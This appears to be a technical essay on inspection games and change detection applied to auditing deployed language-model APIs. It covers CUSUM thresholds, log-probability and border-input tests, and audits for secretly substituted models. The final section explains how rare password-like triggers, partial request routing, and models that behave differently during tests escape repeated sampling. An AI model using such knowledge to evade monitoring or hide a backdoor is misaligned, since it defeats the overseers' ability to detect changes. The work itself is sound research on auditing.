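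Von Stengel, building on work by Michael Maschler, studies an inspector who announces the probabilities and commits to following them, for instance by using a random device that others can verify. The probabilities stay the same as before, but the operator now obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. The inspector can still keep secret the date the device selects.

In the three-period example, suppose the inspector loses 1 from an undetected violation and 0.5 from a detected one. Without a commitment, the inspector's expected loss is 0.8. With one, the operator violates only if the inspection has already taken place in the first or second period, because the operator then knows that nobody will return. This happens half the time, so the expected loss falls to 0.5.

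## Limiting false alarms while evidence accumulates

A broken seal is easy to see, but measurements and model answers vary even when nothing has changed. So the inspector has to decide how far a result can be from the baseline before it counts as a change.

### Threshold and batch size

A higher alarm threshold lowers α but raises β. Suppose results follow a normal distribution and a change raises their mean by δ standard deviations. The inspector averages n checks and reports a change if the average lies more than z of its own standard deviations above the baseline. Then

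α = 1 − Φ(z) and p = Φ(δ√n − z)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Avenhaus and Krieger use this test with a single result and a shift of 1.5 standard deviations. At α = 5%, it detects the shift 44% of the time. At 1% that falls to 20%, and at 0.1% to 6%. More data can improve p without raising α: averaging four checks at α = 1% lifts the 20% to 75%.

With yes-or-no checks and a fixed share of altered items, splitting the work into smaller batches never lengthened the mean latency, which approached the floor of 1/(Bd). With noisy checks, small batches can take much longer to reveal a change. Suppose an auditor scores one model answer an hour and accepts one false alarm a year. Testing every answer separately means 8,760 tests a year, so α can be at most 1/8,760 per test. Testing batches of n answers allows α = n/8,760. The table shows what happens when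 the mean score shifts by half a standard deviation at the start of a batch.

| Answers per test | α | p | Mean latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0007 | 58 days |
| 10 | 0.0011 | 0.07 | 5.9 days |
| 24 | 0.0027 | 0.37 | 2.7 days |
| 38 | 0.0043 | 0.68 | 2.3 days |
| 72 | 0.0082 | 0.97 | 3.1 days |
| 168 | 0.019 | over 0.999 | 7.0 days |

A single answer has to exceed 3.7 standard deviations to set off the alarm, which remains unlikely after a shift of half a standard deviation. Averaging more answers reduces the noise, so p, the chance that a batch sets off the alarm, at first grows much faster than the batch size. Once p is close to 1, a larger batch only delays detection. The best batch size for this shift is about 38 answers, but for a shift of 0.1 standard deviations it would be about 360, with a mean latency of 27 days.

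The best batch size also depends on the kind of change the inspector is looking for. *Should Observations be Grouped for Effective Monitoring of Multivariate Process Variability?* (2019) simulated changes in the spread of several measurements, with 50,000 runs for each control chart. Some charts detected large changes fastest with batches of three to five, although the paper generally recommends small batches.

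### Thousands of tests a year

False alarms increase with the number of models an auditor monitors. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, queried 189 endpoints, each a model served by a particular provider, every hour. Testing each endpoint hourly for a year would take about 1.66 million tests, which at α = 0.001 would produce about 1,660 false alarms, or four to five a day. The average would be the same if successive tests shared data, but the alarms would come in clusters. Even if every endpoint changed once a year and the test caught every change, about nine in ten alarms would be false.

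Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used a far stricter rule, reporting a change only when the test statistic exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations and also passed a fixed minimum.

If an auditor tests each answer on its own, a stricter limit on false alarms greatly delays detection. To keep false alarms to one a year across all 189 endpoints, the auditor would have to raise the threshold from 3.7 to 4.9 standard deviations. The mean latency for a shift of half a standard deviation would then rise from 58 days to 17 years.

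Factories have the same trouble with control charts in which each point is assessed separately. Adding alarm rules can make these charts more sensitive, but *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from a quality control textbook, warns that this also makes false alarms much more frequent. The chapter recommends charts that combine past observations instead.

### Page's cumulative sum

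In 1954 E. S. Page proposed the cumulative-sum procedure, or CUSUM, which carries evidence over from one check to the next. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes a form of it.

1. Specify how results vary without a change, and how they would vary after the change that matters.
2. Give each result a score, the logarithm of its probability after the change divided by its probability without one. For a normal mean that rises by δ, the score is δ(x − δ/2), where x is the result's distance from the baseline in standard deviations.
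3. Add the score to a running total. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a threshold, h.

For a shift of 0.5, the score is 0.5x − 0.125. Suppose seven results lie 0.1, 1.2, −0.9, 1.5, 0.8, −0.2 and 1.1 standard deviations from the baseline. The running total after each result is 0, 0.475, 0, 0.625, 0.9, 0.675 and 1.1. No single result is unusual, but the last four together are beginning to count as evidence.

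Before a change, the scores average −0.125, so the total keeps returning to zero. After the change, they average +0.125 and the total climbs. Without the reset to zero, a year of normal results would push the total so low that it might take another year to recover after a later change.

Xie, Zou and colleagues show a simulated run in which the mean rises by 0.1 standard deviations after 500 observations. With a threshold of h = 2, CUSUM raises the alarm 60 observations after the change. With h = 1, it would have raised a false alarm at observation 112. The 60-observation delay was short by chance, since the mean delay at h = 2 is about 250 observations.

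### How fast detection can be

A CUSUM chart that runs for long enough will eventually raise a false alarm, so a single α does not describe it well. Statisticians instead use γ, the mean number of checks between false alarms. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review of such methods, reports that γ grows exponentially with the threshold h, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to it. Raising h by 1 therefore makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer but adds only a fixed number of checks to the delay.

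Gary Lorden, a mathematician at Caltech, showed in 1971 how good this trade-off is. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, explain, he asked which procedure has the shortest worst-case mean delay among all those that keep γ above a given value. When false alarms are very rare, the shortest delay is approximately

delay ≈ ln(γ)/I

and CUSUM achieves it. Here I is the average information per check, meaning the average score after the change. For a normal mean that shifts by δ standard deviations, I = δ²/2. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the result to the point where a language model starts making things up, explains it as a debt of evidence. The detector must collect ln(γ) units before it stops, and each check contributes I units on average.

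With hourly checks and one false alarm a year, γ is 8,760 and ln(γ) is 9.08. A shift of 0.5 standard deviations gives I = 0.125 and a delay of 73 hours, or about 3 days. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations, five times smaller, gives I = 0.005 and a delay of 76 days, which is 25 times as long.

These figures are too pessimistic for planning, because Lorden's formula is only the leading term when γ is very large. For normally distributed checks, a closer approximation uses x = h + 1.17δ and gives

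γ ≈ (eˣ − x − 1)/I and delay ≈ (x − 1 + e⁻ˣ)/I

Setting h to ln(γ) would produce delays close to Lorden's, but false alarms would occur only about once every 14 years for the larger shift and once every 225 years for the smaller one. An auditor who accepts one false alarm a year can lower the threshold to about 6.4 for the larger shift and 3.8 for the smaller one. The next table compares the resulting mean delays.

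| Shift in standard deviations | Single hourly tests | Best batch | CUSUM | Lorden's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58 days | 2.3 days | 2.0 days | 3.0 days |
| 0.1 | 248 days | 27 days | 24 days | 76 days |

The batch figures assume that the change starts at the beginning of a batch. If it starts halfway through a batch of 38, the old and new answers mix, and the mean delay for the larger shift rises from 2.3 to 2.8 days. CUSUM avoids this problem because it has no fixed batches. JMP, which makes statistics software, quotes a textbook by Montgomery that advises using batches with CUSUM only when there is a significant economy of scale or another valid reason.

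CUSUM's advantage over single hourly tests is greatest when false alarms have to be very rare. Allowing only one false alarm a year across all 189 endpoints would raise CUSUM's mean delay from 2.0 to 3.7 days for a shift of 0.5 standard deviations. With single hourly tests, the same limit would raise the mean delay to 17 years.

The auditor still has to choose which shift to design the chart for, and a small one is safer. A chart designed for a shift of 0.1 detects a shift of 0.5 in about 3.5 days, only a day and a half later than a chart designed for 0.5. But a chart designed for 0.5 takes 57 days to detect a shift of 0.1, more than twice the shortest possible time.

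Another way to handle repeated testing is to limit the chance of any false alarm, however long monitoring lasts. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes such a test for spotting when a model's attempt at a task is going wrong. The test multiplies the probability ratios of successive results and raises the alarm if the product reaches 1/α, where α is the limit on the chance of a false alarm. This works well when an attempt is either good or bad from the start. It is much slower to detect a change that comes late, because the product tends to shrink while results are normal and is never reset. With hourly checks, α = 5% and a shift of half a standard deviation that begins after 30 normal days, the test would need about another 31 days to detect the shift.

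All these calculations assume independent checks. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that this assumption is often unrealistic for deployed models, because users adapt their prompts to earlier answers and the documents a model draws on change over time. If neighbouring hourly results have a correlation of 0.5 that fades over the following hours, a CUSUM chart set for one false alarm a year would raise one roughly every week. An auditor can avoid this by using a long record of normal results with the same correlation to set the threshold.

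### Fixed and moving baselines

An auditor who compares each result only with the previous one can miss a large change made in small steps, as in protracted diversion. Suppose a model's score shifts by 0.05 standard deviations a day, and the auditor compares the average of 24 hourly answers with the previous day's average at α = 0.001. The chance of an alarm is about 0.2% on any one day, compared with 0.1% if the score were not shifting, and about 5% over 30 days. By then the score has moved 1.5 standard deviations, and the auditor would detect the change with probability 0.98 by comparing that day's average with the first day's.

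The alarm rule of Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues compares two adjacent windows of 24 answers each. This suits their aim of finding sudden changes, but a change spread over several weeks could probably escape detection.

A fixed baseline catches slow change but also flags harmless drift. If a routine software update shifts the scores slightly, every later comparison will include that difference, and alarms will continue until the auditor accepts the new level. In simulations of AI agents that learn from one another, *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) found that fixed baselines flagged legitimate learning, while moving baselines missed slow sabotage. An auditor can reduce the problem by updating the working baseline only after explaining a difference, and by keeping the original baseline to limit the total change allowed in the model.

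The baseline also needs enough data. An average of 100 answers has a standard error of 0.1 standard deviations, as large as the smaller shift in the examples. An error of that size in the baseline could easily trigger a false alarm on a CUSUM chart designed for that shift. With 2,500 answers, the standard error falls to 0.02.

### False alarms in unannounced inspections

With only a few visits a year, false alarms have much less effect on the schedule. In 2011 Avenhaus and Krieger added false alarms to their model of two visits a year, in which the operator watches the inspector. Both sides lose something from a false alarm, and the game continues once they have cleared it up. The inspector's best dates move earlier by an amount that depends on α times the operator's loss from a false alarm.

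That amount is usually tiny. In the earlier example, the visits fall at the end of March and the end of June, and each has a 50% chance of detection. If α is 1% and a false alarm harms the operator as much as a month of undetected violation would benefit it, the visits move about six and nine hours earlier. Avenhaus and Krieger conclude that planners can ignore false alarms when choosing dates, though clearing them up may cause practical problems.

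The conclusion fails if false alarms are both frequent and expensive. In one of Avenhaus and Krieger's examples, α times the cost of a false alarm equals 1.2 months of the operator's gains, and the best inspection dates move to about 2 and 4.5 months into the year. The operator's break-even time must also rise from 6 to 7.5 months for the schedule to deter a violation, because an operator who obeys the rules still pays for false alarms. But the model caps the cost of one false alarm at a year's gains, so this example requires an α above 10%.

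False alarms can also reveal a hidden inspection. Rothenstein and Zamir consider one inspection a year that the operator notices only if it raises an alarm. After a false alarm, the operator knows that nobody will return before the year-end check and starts the violation at once. Even so, with β = 0.5, raising α from zero to 5% lengthens the mean latency of 7.3 months by only about half a day.

These results treat α and β as given, but an inspector who sets the threshold chooses both. Avenhaus and Krieger show that a low α can encourage cheating. In one example, the operator can't observe the single visit, a violation shifts the measurement by 1.5 standard deviations, and the operator breaks even after eight months. The mean latency is 9.8 months at α = 1%, so the operator gains by cheating, but it falls to 7.7 months at α = 5%, so the operator does better to comply. The lowest α that deters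 cheating is about 4.3%. Avenhaus and Krieger consider the method mainly of theoretical interest because it requires knowing both sides' gains and losses.

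## Measuring how visible a change to a deployed model is

An inspector can work out detectability, d, in the cask store by counting seals, but an auditor has to measure d for a language model by experiment.

### Trying a test on altered copies

The experiment needs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The auditor first compares the original model with itself, perhaps 1,000 times. The scores vary a little even though the model hasn't changed, and the auditor sets the alarm threshold so that only a share α of them exceed it. Then the auditor alters a copy in a known way and compares it with the original, again 1,000 times. The share of these comparisons that set off the alarm is the detection probability, p, also called the power of the test. Repeating the experiment with more queries shows how many queries the test needs to reach a power of, say, 0.95.

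Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues built TinyChange for this purpose. It contains 290 altered copies, 58 for each of five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They trained some copies further on 1 to 512 real conversations, using either full fine-tuning or LoRA, a method that takes less compute and changes the weights far less. In other copies, they added random noise to the weights or deleted anywhere from about one weight in 1,000 to all of them.

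They report the results as a ROC AUC, the chance that a random comparison with an altered copy scores higher than one with an unaltered copy. A useless test has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. AUC is useful for ranking tests, but it can't be converted into latency because it averages over all alarm thresholds. An hourly test needs a very low α, and two tests with the same AUC can differ greatly in power at that α.

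The models in TinyChange are also small. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on a closed commercial model because they have no copy to alter, so applying the measured sensitivity to such a model is an extrapolation.

### Comparing samples of answers

In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin framed the task as model equality testing, which means testing whether an API gives the same distribution of answers as a trusted reference. Their auditor collects several answers to each prompt from both sources and measures the distance between two answers by counting the positions at which their characters differ. If both sources serve the same model, answers from different sources should be no further apart on average than answers from the same source. The auditor then shuffles the answers between the two groups several hundred times and flags a difference if the original groups are further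 apart than the shuffled groups in 95% of the shuffles.

This test requires only text, but it requires a large amount. With 25 prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), it reached an AUC of 0.67 on TinyChange. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues deleted weights at random or by size, the test reliably detected the change only once half the weights had been removed.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, get more information from each query by assuming that the auditor has the claimed model's weights. The auditor must pay for answers from the API but can generate any number of reference answers locally.

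1. Send 100 ordinary user prompts to the API, once each.
2. Generate 100 answers to each prompt with the local copy.
3. Score every answer by how far down the local model's list of likely next tokens its own tokens stood, averaged on a logarithmic scale.
4. Find the rank of the API's answer among the 100 local answers to the same prompt.
5. If the API serves the same model, the 100 ranks should be spread evenly. Raise the alarm if they are so uneven that chance would produce this less than 5% of the time.

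In the experiments, the provider secretly sends a share of the requests to an altered model. The table gives the power averaged over all shares from 0 to 100%, with 100 API queries in both tests.

| Hidden change | Rank test | Gao's test |
|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 4 bits, Llama 3B | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits, Mistral 7B | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits, Gemma 9B | 0.39 | 0.21 |
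| Weights rounded to 8 bits, same three models | 0.05–0.13 | 0.04–0.16 |
| System prompts that switch off safety limits | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

At α = 5%, a test that raised alarms at random would score 0.05. The rank test could therefore barely detect the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. The hidden system prompts were much easier to detect because they change what the model talks about. In another experiment, the rank test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through them.

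Zhu and colleagues then compared live services with their own copies of the models. The rank test flagged a difference for Llama in 96% of trials at the provider Nebius and 99% at Novita. For Mistral at Hugging Face, Gao's test flagged a difference in every trial, while the rank test did so in only 19%. The service was leaving out a space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, Gao's test flagged a difference in 21% of trials.

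### Watching a single token

An auditor who wants to know only whether an endpoint has changed can compare its current outputs with its earlier ones, which takes much less data. Before a model generates a token, it assigns a probability to every possible token, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found that 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these logarithms.

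These log-probabilities vary between identical requests, partly because a server processes requests in batches and the other requests in a batch affect the arithmetic. The auditor therefore has to average over repeated requests. The auditor sends the letter "x" ten times and asks for one token of output each time. For each token in the returned lists, the auditor compares its mean log-probability with the mean from ten earlier requests. The score is the average of these differences. The auditor again shuffles the answers between the two groups to check whether the score is unusual.

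On TinyChange, this log-probability test had an AUC of 0.915. It could detect the removal of only one weight in 1,024, or a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All the tests had difficulty detecting LoRA updates. A test using 100 multiple-choice algebra questions had an AUC of 0.878. Their confidence intervals overlap widely, so the log-probability test may not be more accurate overall, but it is far cheaper. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly sampling would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for Gao's test.

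The $0.14 a year pays for one query an hour. A comparison needs ten new answers, so it takes ten hours after a change for all of them to come from the changed model. Collecting ten new answers every hour would remove most of that delay and cost about $1.40 a year at the same prices.

Providers can also make such queries more expensive or impossible. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter, but not through its own API. That makes a one-token query up to 12 times as expensive.

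Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found a way to detect changes without log-probabilities. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable one. A small change to the weights then usually leaves the answer the same, unless two tokens are tied as the most probable. For prompts with such a tie, called "border inputs", the model's choice depends on tiny rounding differences, so the answer varies from one request to the next. A slight change to the weights breaks the tie, and one of the two answers stops appearing. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the evidence per query grows without limit for border inputs and shrinks to nothing for ordinary prompts.

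To find border inputs, the auditor sends very short prompts three times each and keeps those whose answers vary. The baseline is 50 answers to each of five such prompts. In every later check, the auditor sends each of the five prompts three times, 15 queries in all, and compares the frequency of each answer with the baseline.

A single tied prompt would not be enough to detect a change reliably, because an unchanged model would give the same answer three times in a row in a quarter of all checks if its two top answers are equally likely. The chance that this happens on all five prompts is about 0.001. An auditor who checks hourly and raises an alarm only when all five prompts repeat their answers would still get about nine false alarms a year.

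In experiments with nine models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Gao's test, also run at temperature zero, reached 0.61 at about the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. Not every endpoint has border inputs, however. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues looked for them on 131 endpoints and found at least one on 73 to 78%, depending on how hard they searched.

### Suspected changes on live services

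In the largest field study, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used the log-probability test to monitor 189 endpoints of ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They collected over 1.7 million responses but did not follow every endpoint for the whole period. Observation time summed across endpoints was 42.8 years, an average of less than three months each. They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

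| Provider | Endpoints | Years observed | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

At this rate, an average endpoint would show a suspected change about every 14 months. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which made up most of the sample but which users might expect to be more stable because their published weights don't change. If OpenAI, xAI and Azure served only closed models, open-weight models accounted for about three-quarters of the observation time and changed roughly four times as often as closed ones. Hosting could explain the difference, since developers run most of the closed endpoints in the study, while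 outside companies serve most of the open-weight models with their own software.

The figure of 37 is not an exact count of changed models. Two of the changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint of the same model. In a case at Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the returned tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change in the software that splits text into tokens. The strict alarm rule must also have left small changes undetected. Without knowing what the providers did, nobody can work out how many alarms were false or how many changes the study missed.

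In June and July 2025, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked some of the providers about changes the team had suspected up to then. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Nebius's answer makes it more likely that some of the seven alarms there reflected real changes, but it does not confirm any of them.

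Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues did obtain a confirmation in a smaller study. They checked border inputs on 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One matches an entry in the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, on 29 January 2026. Two more changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected requests for that model on 23 January, so the other two hosts may have done the same, but Together AI's changelog is weak evidence about their servers.

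If a second statistical test agrees with the first, the auditor can be more confident that the answers differ, but still doesn't know why. With an open-weight model, the auditor can also run the published weights locally. If the API's answers match the local copy's before the alarm and stop matching afterwards, something about the model or its settings has changed, but the cause could be a new system prompt or new weights. With a closed model, outsiders usually depend on the provider to tell them what changed.

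Rules that make alarms more credible also delay them. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues counted a change only if the score had been low for at least four days and then stayed high for at least four more. The second condition adds four days to the latency and excludes any change that the provider reverses sooner.

### Honest differences in serving

Honest providers run the same model with different temperatures, default system prompts and repetition penalties, usually without documenting them. An auditor who compares a provider's answers with those of a local copy, to check whether the provider serves the model it advertises, has to allow for these differences. The null hypothesis, which is the assumption the test tries to reject, has to be that the provider runs the advertised model in one of the ways an honest provider might. If it is instead that the API behaves exactly like the local copy,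 the auditor will wrongly accuse honest providers.

Changing only the chip can push a test's alarm rate above α. Zhu and colleagues ran identical weights on two types of graphics processor, with α set to 5%. The rank test raised the alarm in up to 9.4% of trials, and Gao's test in up to 14.2%.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026), one of two papers on such audits from that month, describes a test that allows for the honest differences. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights but only text from the API. The auditor scores each answer by how much less probable its tokens are under the claimed model than the tokens of that model's own answers typically are. Honest settings shift the scores of the whole batch together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out. The auditor therefore finds the temperature at which the scores average zero, which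 removes most of the common shift, and then counts the answers whose scores are still more than three standard deviations too high.

Mei and colleagues generated answers from each claimed model under 16 to 19 honest configurations. For each configuration, they found the count that only 5% of honest batches exceed, and they set the alarm threshold at the highest of these counts. They then tested the audit on 26 endpoints that they judged honest, each serving either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. No endpoint had a false alarm rate above 6.9%.

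The rate of false detections depended heavily on which configurations counted as honest. The developer of Qwen applies a penalty on its own service. When Mei and colleagues left penalties out of the honest set, the audit wrongly flagged the developer's own service as running a substituted model in 27% of trials with short answers. Including penalties reduced this rate to 3.5%.

Every configuration added to the honest set can raise the threshold and make real substitution harder to detect. When Mei and colleagues calibrated Gao's test and the rank test to the same honest set, neither test could, with 200 requests, detect any substitution of 10% of the answers. Zhu and colleagues report averages from the easier comparison with a single reference configuration.

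Auditors also have to decide which deployments count as honest. Zhu and colleagues treat weights rounded to 4 bits as a substitution, but Mei and colleagues include them in the honest set. One provider discloses that it adds its own system prompt, and the audit flagged it in 79% of trials with short answers and 99% with long ones. A customer may well want to know about that prompt, but its presence doesn't show that the provider has swapped the model.

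The other October paper, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), deals with relay services, which resell access to models that other companies run. Its method requires no access to weights, only to the relay and a trusted endpoint, usually the developer's own. The auditor uses five simple questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as picking a number, a letter or a colour. Each model gives some of these answers much more often than others, and the common answers differ between models. The auditor asks the trusted endpoint each question 1,000 times and the relay 50 times, then uses a chi-squared test to compare how often each answer occurs. A final test at α = 5% combines the five results in a way that lets one very unusual result dominate.

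Miao and colleagues tested all 240 possible full replacements of one model by another in a set of 16. For four claimed models, they also report the share of correct decisions, which exceeded 99.5% with 250 requests. This share covers 15 substitutes but only one honest case, so a test that always raised the alarm would score 94%. A score above 99.5% still means the audit missed at most about 0.5% of substitutions on average and raised false alarms in at most 8% of honest audits.

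These false alarm rates apply only if the relay keeps the settings the auditor requested. In another experiment, Miao and colleagues kept the model and changed only its instructions or settings. When the instructions were, for example, to answer in lowercase or in a particular data format, the audit rejected an unchanged DeepSeek model in 99 to 100% of trials. Even a neutral system prompt or a lower limit on answer length could trigger an alarm for some models. An alarm from this audit is therefore good evidence that the relay behaves differently from the original, but weak evidence that it serves another model.

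### When only some requests go to another model

A provider that wants to save money without being noticed can send a small share of its requests to a cheaper model. This weakens any test that compares averages or whole distributions. If 10% of the answers come from the substitute, the distribution shifts by only a tenth as much as under full replacement. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for small shifts, the number of queries their test needs grows with the inverse square of the shift. By that rule, detecting a 10% share takes about 100 times as many queries as detecting full replacement.

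Mei and colleagues count individual suspicious answers, which works better when only a small share of the answers comes from a substitute model. They collected real answers from several substitute models and mixed them with answers from the claimed model. The table gives the power of their test with 200 requests when the claimed model is Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
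| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, short answers | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (smaller sibling), short answers | 0.29 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release), short answers | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| The same, long answers | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| The same from the developer's platform, long answers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Detection depends at least as much on which model is substituted as on its share of the answers. The audit easily detects a model from another family because its answers are unusual for Qwen3.8. The previous release is harder to detect because its answers are much more like its successor's. With short answers, the audit raises an alarm only if more than seven of the 200 stand out, and at a 10% share only about 20 come from the substitute. Across both claimed models and both answer lengths, power at a 10% share was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 cases.

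These figures can also be used to estimate d roughly. For the previous release at 10% with short answers, the power with 100 requests is 0.19. If every request had the same independent chance of revealing the substitution, d would be about 0.002. This is the altered share, 0.1, times a chance of about 2% that the test recognises an altered answer. The formula for large populations then predicts a power of 0.34 with 200 requests and 0.57 with 400. Mei and colleagues measured 0.33 and 0.62, so the formula works quite well here. By the 3/d rule, a 95% chance of detection would take roughly 1,400 requests.

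Miao and colleagues study mixed traffic only in simulations. They estimate the share of requests sent to another model but don't report the power to detect the substitution. When that share was half, their estimate was typically off by six percentage points with 250 requests and three with 1,000.

### From power to latency

The cost of queries rarely prevents frequent audits. The next table converts the published costs to a cost per test. These costs are based on the prices of different models, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

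| Test | What the auditor needs besides text answers | New queries | API cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's test | Reference answers | 250 | about 17 cents |
| Zhu and colleagues | The model's weights | 100 | not reported |
| Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues | Log-probabilities | 10 | about 0.02 cents |
| Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues | Temperature set to zero | 15 | about 0.03 cents |
| Mei and colleagues | The model's weights | 200 | 0.7–16 cents |
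| Miao and colleagues | A trusted endpoint | 250 | 0.3–4.8 cents |

Mei and colleagues' audit also takes two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. Miao and colleagues' audit needs a new set of reference answers whenever the original model changes, and each set costs 6 to 96 cents.

For a test with a published power p, the mean latency is T/p in the worst case, when the change begins just after an audit. The next table gives worst-case latencies calculated this way for one audit a day. Nobody has measured them directly. The first four rows use the audit of Mei and colleagues with 200 short answers, and the last row uses that of Miao and colleagues with 250 requests.

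| Change | p | Mean latency | 95% detected within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of requests go to the previous release | 0.09 | 11 days | 32 days |
| 10% go to the previous release | 0.33 | 3.0 days | 8 days |
| 25% go to the previous release | 0.73 | 1.4 days | 3 days |
| 10% go to the smaller sibling | 0.83 | 1.2 days | 2 days |
| Another model answers every request | over 0.99 | 1.0 day | 1 day |

Halving the share of rerouted requests from 10% to 5% almost quadruples the mean time to detection, from three days to 11. However, the provider gives out only about twice as many substituted answers before it is detected.

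Splitting the same 200 daily requests into more or fewer audits has little effect on detection latency. For the previous release at 10%, two daily audits of 100 requests each give a mean latency of 2.6 days, and one audit of 400 requests every two days gives 3.2 days. Auditing twice a day is slightly faster, but it doubles the number of chances for a false alarm compared with a single daily audit.

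False alarms limit the frequency of these audits more than money does. On the honest Qwen endpoint with the highest false-alarm rate for short answers, 3.5%, a daily audit would raise about 13 false alarms a year. On 15 of the 17 honest Qwen endpoints, the rate was at most 0.4%, or one or two a year. The relay audit, with α at 5%, would raise about 18 a year. An auditor could repeat the audit after each alarm and act only if the second audit also raises one, which would cut these numbers sharply if the errors are independent. But an honest provider with an unusual setting would fail the second audit as well.

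Misses can repeat in the same way, and T/p then greatly understates the latency. With long answers from the previous release on the developer's own platform, Mei and colleagues detected a share of 10% in almost none of 1,000 simulated audits of 200 requests each, and doubling the number of requests did not help. For such a change p is practically zero, so auditing every hour instead of every day would not speed up detection.

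## Changes that repeated sampling misses

Frequent inspections shorten the time to detection only if each one has a real chance of revealing the change. That chance can be close to zero because the change appears too rarely, the test cannot detect it, it lies outside what the inspector checks, or the system behaves differently during a test.

### Rare triggers

Suppose a change makes a model give a harmful answer to one query in a million and leaves every other answer unchanged. An auditor who sends 200 random queries a day will trigger it once every 5,000 days on average, or about 14 years. If the service handles a million requests a day, users will receive about 5,000 harmful answers in that time. By the 3/d rule, a 95% chance of triggering the change takes three million queries, or 41 years. Splitting the 200 daily queries into more frequent audits doesn't help, because the latency is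 already at its floor of 1/(Bd).

The auditor's main obstacle is recognising the harmful answers, not paying for the queries. At roughly 0.07 cents a query, the price of Gao's test, three million queries cost about $2,000, and a program could send them in a month. But only about three of the answers would be harmful, and a filter that wrongly flags one normal answer in 10,000 would also flag about 300 harmless ones. A test that compares whole distributions of answers could not detect so small a shift.

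Targeted queries can find a change much faster if the auditor guesses the right subject. Suppose all the harmful answers concern one software library, which comes up in one query in 10,000. One in 100 queries about that library then triggers the behaviour, and sending 200 such queries a day would find it in half a day on average. If the auditor picks the wrong subject, none of the targeted queries can trigger the behaviour, and a clean result is no evidence about other subjects.

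A sensible compromise is to send 100 random queries a day and divide the other 100 among 20 suspected subjects. If the changed subject is on the list, the mean latency is about 20 days. If it isn't, the mean is 27 years, compared with 14 when all 200 queries are random. That difference hardly matters because both are far too long.

Neither approach works if the trigger is like a password. There are about 209 billion strings of eight lower-case letters, and trying them all at 200 a day would take almost three million years.

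The auditor may still notice the change without triggering the new behaviour. Training a new behaviour into a model usually alters its other outputs slightly, and the log-probability test can often detect this, though less reliably after LoRA updates. But the test can't detect a routing rule that sends one query in a million to another model and leaves the rest unchanged, and it doesn't indicate what a changed model does.

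### Misses that repeat

The chance that a change goes undetected through k inspections is β^k only if the inspections are independent. That is a reasonable assumption in the cask store, where the inspector draws a new random sample each quarter. It is wrong if the same weakness in the test causes every miss.

Suppose an auditor doesn't know how visible a change is and considers every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely, so that the average is 0.5. If p were known to be 0.5, the change would go undetected through five inspections with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%. With p unknown, the probability is 1/6, or about 17%.

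To see why, imagine drawing six random numbers between 0 and 1. The first is p, and the other five stand for the inspections. An inspection finds the change if its number is below p, which happens with probability p. The change survives all five inspections only if p is the smallest of the six numbers. Each of the six is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance of survival is 1/6. By the same argument, the chance for k inspections is 1/(k + 1).

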